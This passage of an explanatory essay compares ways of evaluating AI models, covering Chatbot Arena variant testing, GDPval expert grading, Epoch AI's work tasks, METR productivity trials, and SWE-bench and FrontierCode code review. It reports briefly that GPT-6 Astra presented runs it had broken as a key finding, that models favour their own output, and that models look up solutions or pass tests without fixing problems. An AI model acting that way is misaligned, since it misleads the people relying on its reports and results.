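| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 10 points |
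| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 11 points |

Fifteen extra points raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent only from 50% to 52%. But the leading models' scores are so close that a gain that size can change the order at the top. In the general ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, 15 points separated first place from third.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling the site's operators. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena, the operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error, each around 20 points, overlapped. It was right that the gap was ordinary noise, since identical models with such margins would differ by 17 points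 or more about a quarter of the time. But a company still benefits from this noise if it can discard the lower score.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that an arbitrary spread of scores determined the simulation's result. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck produces after a few thousand votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14 if each variant gets 3,000 votes, so LMArena's figure is about right for luck alone.

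Choosing the best variant is reasonable when the variants really differ, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help with it. In another test, two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. If that gap was mostly real, Cohere had learned which version voters preferred.

New votes gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck. If the site pools the 1,200 votes from the test with 2,000 cast after release, the expected overestimate for the top scorer among ten equally good variants drops from 15 points to about 6. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

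### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Testing many variants also gives a company more of the site's data, because it can keep the prompts that visitors send to its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 2 million battles and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. By its estimate, Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles. The highest daily share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

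LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from other open models, but the two groups total 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often so that visitors get better answers. It added that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter variants as far as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew of the option.

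Past prompts are useful to a developer because users send some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

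| Training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The versions trained on Arena data gave much better answers to Arena-like prompts but did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena fairly objected that a model rather than human voters had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain doesn't show that the models' Arena ratings would rise. The objection doesn't explain why the improvement didn't carry over to MMLU, though a knowledge test may be a poor measure of conversation quality.

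### The general ranking and the expert ranking

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. By 22 November, the text ranking covered 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and the tenth-placed model had 1,501, so Gemini should win only about 54% of votes between the two.

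In November 2025 the site added a ranking based on expert-level prompts, which make up about 5.5% of the total. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model classifies each prompt by whether it shows an expert's reasoning, using only the prompt itself. Nobody checks the voters' qualifications, so some of these prompts might come from non-experts. One prompt that qualified was a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in game theory, which a student might also have written.

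The expert ranking differs a good deal from the general one. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on data from 1 December 2025, with style control applied. Among the top 30 models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 84 points on expert prompts. In random samples of the same number of votes from all prompts, the gap averaged 56 points, so the smaller number of expert votes doesn't explain the wider gap.

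| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

The two models were nearly tied on the general ranking, but Opus should win about 65% of votes on expert prompts. Versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost 9, though Opus 4.5 gained more without the extra reasoning than with it.

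A wider spread means that voters on these prompts agree more often about which model is better, though they may still be wrong. The scores are also less precise. When the ranking started, the leading model's margin of error was 26 points, larger than its 17-point lead over the second-place model. Still, a company that wants a model for specialist work has good reason to prefer this ranking. It is consistent with the earlier finding that the crowd agrees with experts, because the two groups can agree about answers to everyday questions while harder questions put the models in a different order.

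### Votes and passive measures

Chatbot Arena voters deliberately compare two answers to the same prompt. In contrast, a product records return visits and session length passively, while the user is doing something else. These measures can rise even when the replies are bad, such as when a customer has to keep writing back to get a refund.

One advantage of passive measures is that they cover everyone who uses the product for its real purpose. Arena's voters are volunteers, and they can vote before they have run the code or followed the advice. Their interests also differ from those of most companies' customers. Singh and colleagues note that in a set of 33,000 conversations from the site, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A shop can use the ranking to decide which models to try first, but it still has to test them on the complaints it receives.

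Voters can reject both answers, which gives some evidence of whether the better one was good enough to use. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, found that voters rejected both answers in 17–20% of battles between the top 25 models before reasoning models appeared, and in about 9% in the most recent period. For expert-level software prompts, the share fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. People now ask for harder things, so the fall may understate how much the models have improved.

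Arena has begun to use users' behaviour as well as their votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a measure that uses corrections made during a conversation, and gives repeated corrections more weight than a single one that is resolved immediately. Users who correct a model aren't trying to rank it, but unlike a return visit, a correction points to a particular fault.

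## GDPval: professionals compare finished work without knowing who made it

Chatbot Arena's expert ranking is based on difficult prompts, but anyone can vote on the answers. GDPval, a test of paid professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, uses graders from the relevant profession, so lawyers grade legal work and nurses grade nursing work. A grader receives two or more finished pieces of work for the same request, typically including one by a professional, and ranks them without knowing who made which.

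### Where the tasks came from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector it takes the occupations, usually five, that have the highest total wages among those consisting mainly of computer work. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its duties as digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year.

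People from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer turned a piece of real work into a request, attached any files it needed and supplied the finished product. Other professionals reviewed every task, five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and calculates its scores from those.

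In one public task, which the testing company Artificial Analysis reproduces in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band. The bass player also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a connection box, and the drummer sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors. Many different drawings would be acceptable, but one that left out the accordion would cause problems at the venue.

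In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for tracking where the most expensive models will be worth their price. But OpenAI wanted to know how AI might affect the labour market, and most people work in fields other than chip design.

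### What a judgement cost

OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each of seven models, and three professionals graded each attempt against the human's work. For each model, that makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. The graders also wrote down their reasons. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the content alone, so the grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its name.

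Professionals took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work for the first time, which costs $86 at median wages. At that price, grading one model costs about $170,000. The actual cost may be lower, because graders get faster once they know a task, or higher, because people this senior earn more than the median.

Anyone who uses a model for such work has to review it too. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the task takes her and w the model's win rate, then

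expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

A professional takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task herself and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected time if she tries it first is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, and trying it first would have added about an hour. A model has to win about 27% of the time (109/404) before it saves any time. The formula leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that she fails to notice.

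The best model in that first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have since replaced it. According to the graders, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 points. The graders were right to consider formatting, since a client would also object to text running off a slide. But a low win rate did not necessarily mean that the model lacked professional knowledge.

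The work that lost these comparisons also varied widely in quality. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% bad or worse. That 29% includes the roughly 3% they called catastrophic, for faults such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

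### The best score a grader can reach

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To check it, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined

agreement = average of (1 − |one grader's verdict − the other's|)

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. The gap is proportionally larger when measured from the 50% agreement expected by chance, which the experts beat by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16.

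The 71% is easy to mistake for the highest score any grader could get. Leave ties aside, and suppose that one piece in each pair really is better and that every expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, which gives p ≈ 0.82

A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert 82% of the time, and the other 18% would be the expert's mistakes. The automated grader's 65.7% agreement would mean that it picks the better piece 74% of the time.

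But experts may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose they never make mistakes, but are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest. Agreement of 70.8% would then mean they are unanimous on about 42% of pairs and evenly split on the other 58%. In that case, no grader could agree with a single expert more than 71% of the time.

The limit therefore lies between 71% and 82%, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show where. It is probably below 82%, because the experts can't have been equally unreliable on every pair. If they had erred on 18% of comparisons for every model, GPT-4o would have won at least 18% of its comparisons even if all its work had been worse than the professionals', and it won 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models approach the professionals'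 level, experts will presumably disagree more and the limit will fall.

So a company that advertises 95% agreement with individual experts on work like this has probably tested its grader on easier pairs or counted agreement differently. If experts disagree because they make mistakes, asking more of them raises the limit on agreement. With p at 0.82, a majority of three is right 92% of the time. Asking more experts doesn't help much if they disagree about what makes a good memo, because the vote then only records which preference is more common.

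### Ratings without professionals

OpenAI's automated grader had other weaknesses. It agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sound poorly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar problem with a faked 3D design. To catch the fake, a judge had to open the project and inspect the geometry, which a model won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

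Artificial Analysis nevertheless runs a version, GDPval-AA, in which models do all the grading. Two models attempt the same public task, a judge model picks the better result, and the verdicts are converted into ratings with a method related to the one Chatbot Arena uses. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 a panel of three judges replaced it, and a rating of about 1,000 represented the human experts' work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

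Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the current rules. The three judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and each comparison goes to only one of them. The calculation allows for the quality of the judges, estimated from past verdicts. In late November 2026, these models had the highest ratings, counting only each one's best setting.

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
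|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | ±27 |

Opus 5.5, in first place, leads third-place Kimi K3.1 Pro by ten points, so it should win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The margins of error are too wide to determine the order.

OpenAI's original win rate measured how often a model's work was rated better than a professional's. Since the change of grader, the ratings have compared models only with one another. The latest version fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. A rating of 1,866 therefore doesn't show how often a lawyer would prefer another lawyer's memo to the model's. The margins of error also don't account for any preference that all three judges share, such as one for crowded slides.

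Favouritism by judges towards related models doesn't seem to determine the ranking. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second and third although no related model was among the judges, while no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. Favouritism could still move a model a few places when the ratings are this close. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in version 5.0 and now reports it separately.

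### Work that Epoch AI would accept from its staff

A model's work can beat a professional's in a comparison and still be something an employer would send back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested for this by giving models its own work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one researcher tried to hand over three tasks, and the models failed all of them. The researcher also argued for more subjective grading of realistic work.

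In October 2026 Epoch gave six models eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task has a rubric setting out what Epoch expects of an employee, and that the score is the share of rubric items the work satisfies. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

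A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

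A model can score 82% on a rubric and still fail every task. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and the model has an 82% chance of satisfying each one, independently. It will satisfy all 20 only 2% of the time. Even at 95% per item, it would produce fully acceptable work only 36% of the time. Real items aren't independent, and some faults take a minute to fix, so a model that scores 82% may save an employee a good deal of work, but someone still has to find the faults.

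Every task ended in failure partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look too hard for them.

A 17-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. If the difference between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, the average difference over eleven tasks has a standard error of 6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra on the kind of work in Epoch's tasks, but a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

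Graders who know the work can spot faults in a polished write-up that other readers might miss. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November round, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

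Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is unlikely to revise a weak draft of its own. It would also be a poor substitute for Epoch's graders, because it would pass much of the work they rejected.

### Few tasks and particular tastes

Expert review is so expensive that testers use few tasks. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked example, with nine comparisons per task, a model's GDPval win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points across all 220 tasks and about 14 across the five tasks for a single occupation. The win rate on the five legal tasks is therefore too imprecise for a law firm to choose a model by.

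Experts' grades also depend on their taste. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while a staff designer drew a clean, simple one. Another organisation might want the extra detail. Taste is a weaker objection when the grader is the employer, because following the house style is part of the job, but it makes Epoch's scores less useful as a guide for anyone else. GDPval's graders came from many employers, so their verdicts depend less on one organisation's taste, and the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

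In both studies, the models also had an easier start than many employees. GDPval's requests explain the task in full. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks require models to gather more of the context themselves, which may be one reason its verdicts are harsher.

Expert review takes more time when the work is longer. GDPval's graders needed 109 minutes because the tasks take a professional most of a day. A complaints manager who needs two minutes per reply, with the order records open, can read a hundred in under three and a half hours and will probably see at least one example of any fault that occurs in 3% of replies.

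## Code changes: passing tests, user acceptance and maintainers' review

A computer can run code, so automatic tests can check much of it without an expert. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, so two people usually judge the code too. First, the developer who asked for it accepts or rejects it. Then a maintainer, a senior programmer responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main version.

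### One fix, three verdicts

Suppose the shop that sold the cracked kettle has refund software that wrongly leaves out the delivery charge when an order arrives late. A developer asks a coding assistant to fix it. The assistant writes a new function that adds up the price, the tax and the delivery charge, and late orders now get the right refund.

| Judge | What the judge checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
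| Automatic tests | Whether a late order gets the right refund and the older tests still pass | Pass |
| Developer | Whether the problem seems to be gone, after half a minute's reading | Accept |
| Maintainer | Whether the project can live with this code for years | Reject |

The maintainer objects that the project already has a function that calculates this total for cancelled orders. If the tax rules change, somebody will have to remember to update both copies. Refunds paid as store credit also leave out the delivery charge, and the assistant didn't fix those.

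### What acceptance rate measures

Acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's suggestions that developers accept. It is an engagement metric, like thumbs-up clicks, but it covers far more users because people use the product by accepting suggestions.

The early evidence for acceptance rate as a measure of productivity comes from GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) asked Copilot users how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and matched 2,047 replies with four weeks of usage records. Users accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions. Their acceptance rate correlated better with how productive they felt than any other usage measure did, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation between users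 (0.24 squared). Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for coarse monitoring only.

They also checked whether accepted code was still there between 30 seconds and 10 minutes later. Survival tracked the survey answers less well than acceptance did, even though a suggestion that the developer accepts and then deletes has wasted time. Neither measure would catch the duplicate refund function, which may cause no trouble until the tax rules change.

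A company can also raise an assistant's acceptance rate without making it more helpful. Suppose the assistant shows a developer 100 suggestions and she accepts 27. If the company hides the 40 least promising, 3 of which she would have accepted, the rate rises from 27% to 40% (24 out of 60), but she gets less help than before.

### Feeling faster and being faster

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a large difference between how productive developers felt and how productive they were. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one with equal probability. When allowed AI, the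 developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measured time included any revisions made after another developer reviewed the work.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers were also working on large, mature projects that had strict standards and that they knew very well, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

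A company can't infer from a high acceptance rate that its developers are saving time. GitHub's evidence links acceptance only to developers' feeling of being faster, and in this trial that feeling was wrong even about whether AI helped. Acceptance rate could still help in comparing versions of a tool. If all developers overestimate their speed by about the same amount, the version that makes them feel faster may be the faster one.

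METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals for the change in time include zero (−38% to +9%, and −15% to +9%). METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

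Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 45 minutes on two of them and nothing on the rest. AI cuts her total time by 15%, but if she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

In November 2026 METR tried a design in which everyone uses AI. The pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back a task, but the pilot compares only two models with each other. Its outcome, running time, is also something an automatic test can check, so a fast program full of duplicate code would do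 well.

Saving time on writing code can also create extra work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A developer who accepts the refund fix in half a minute may well feel faster, but the maintainer then has to read it carefully.

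### Maintainers review changes that passed the tests

For some time the best-known test of coding models was SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model tries to fix each problem, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) investigated whether the projects would want these fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

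Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis covers the changes that had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. As in GDPval, the reviewers weren't told who or what had written each change, though they may have recognised a model's style or remembered an old change.

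The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the best achievable score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so that 34% counts as 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

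METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on 47 changes, so its standard error is about 7 points and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. The duplicate refund function would fall into this group. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the reported problem at all, despite passing the tests. METR also counted every change that a maintainer rated as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human-written changes met. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about details doesn't explain the result.

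The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. The comparison favored the models in one way, because maintainers had to overlook missing tests.

The choice of judge also changes the estimated length of the tasks a model can handle. METR calculated a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a person needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

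Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that the tests in a real project are often written to check one particular change, so they can be too strict for other valid solutions. If the test for the refund fix calls a function by the name a human author chose, a correct fix that uses a different name fails. METR found a wrongly rejected fix on only one of 27 problems it checked, but it had not picked those problems at random. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026.

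### How FrontierCode grades like a maintainer

Having maintainers read every new model's work would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead has them write down their standards once. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task on a request and a rubric for grading the result. The request is short and leaves the model to work out what the maintainer would want.

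Each criterion in the rubric is either a blocker, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A computer checks the code change against the criteria in several ways.

| Criterion | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works and breaks nothing | Tests that the model has not seen, and the project's own checks |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
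| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
| The code suits the project | A model judge compares it with the maintainer's written criterion |

The model judge therefore never has to assess whether a change is good enough to merge. For the refund fix, it might only have to check whether the code uses the existing function. When tests are too strict, another model adjusts the names and similar details in them to fit the solution, and then the tests run as usual.

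A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria

Suppose the refund task has criteria worth 10 points, and the fix meets all of them except avoiding duplicate code, which is worth 2. The fix scores 80% if the maintainer considers duplication a non-blocker, and zero if they consider it a blocker.

Maintainers can be very particular about which problems should block a change. One task asked models to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. Another maintainer might have accepted it, given that METR's reviewers rejected a third of the human-written changes.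 A rubric applies a standard consistently, but that standard comes from one maintainer.

To find weak rubrics, the writer of each task tries to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes an unusual but valid one to check that it passes. Lu and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly passed solutions is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the original benchmark. Maintainers could check the grading more directly by reviewing a sample of graded changes without seeing the grades.

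Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and larger tasks from more projects. It puts more weight on thoroughness, for instance by requiring a model to fix the same bug in related code that the request didn't mention. The refund fix would fail such a criterion because it ignored store credit. These are the launch scores for six of the models, each at its best setting.

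| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

The top two lost 9 to 11 points and the others 19 or more, so the new version separates the models much more clearly. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, so the company doesn't seem to have designed the test in its own favour.

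*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% in November. The figures come from Anthropic, which ran Fable at a higher effort setting than Carbon, though Fable's highest setting, which cost $44.70 per task, scored lower than the one below it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero and no change can score above 100%, so Fable 5.2 must have produced a mergeable change, by the rubric's standard, in at least 49% of its attempts.

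Models can also cheat by looking up the solution. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. Cognition's rule-based scanner and a model judge check for forbidden access to solutions, and any attempt in which they find it scores zero.

Cognition said at the first release that it had no plans to publish the tasks, so that models couldn't learn them in training. Secrecy protects the scores but makes it hard for outsiders to check the rubrics. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" (*FrontierCode 1.1*) and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including audit results, checks for leaked answers and any requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't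 state. A company choosing a coding assistant can do a smaller audit by running a rubric on changes that its maintainers have already merged or rejected, and counting how often the rubric's verdict matches theirs.

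## MT-Bench: using a strong model to grade others

Cognition gives FrontierCode's model judge one narrow criterion at a time. Most model judges have the broader task of reading two answers and picking the better one. This practice largely goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched people's. Developers still use their test set, MT-Bench, and quote their finding that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time.

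### Questions, prompts and votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

The pairwise comparison prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge has to explain its comparison briefly and then choose A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells it to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but the judges still showed position and length biases.

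With a second prompt, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models, because comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question. Fifty models need 1,225 comparisons but only 50 scores. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the developer changes the judge. When neither method produced a tie, GPT-4's scores and comparisons favoured the same answer 97% of the time.

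A model's MT-Bench score can rise a lot without the model gaining much knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on about 3,000 good ChatGPT conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The training had mostly taught it a style of answering that GPT-4 rated highly.

To check GPT-4's judgments, 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. They earned $20 for 20 questions. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed them GPT-4's explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something the voters had missed, or they may only have been persuasive.

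### What the 85% counts

These are the figures for answers to the first question in each conversation.

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human expert | 85% | 66% |
| Two human experts | 81% | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

The well-known 85% agreement figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the human picked a winner. It leaves out the other 484 (36%), which were the difficult ones. In those, GPT-4 or the human called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which the researchers also counted as a tie. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of those 484.

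As with GDPval, a judge can agree with the experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three experts. Zheng and colleagues calculated the highest possible agreement by comparing individual experts with the experts' majority vote. It was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 was 5 and 15 points short, respectively.

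Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the models are. It was about 70% for pairs with similar win rates and nearly 100% for very unequal pairs. A shop comparing two versions of its complaints assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Position bias and the swap test

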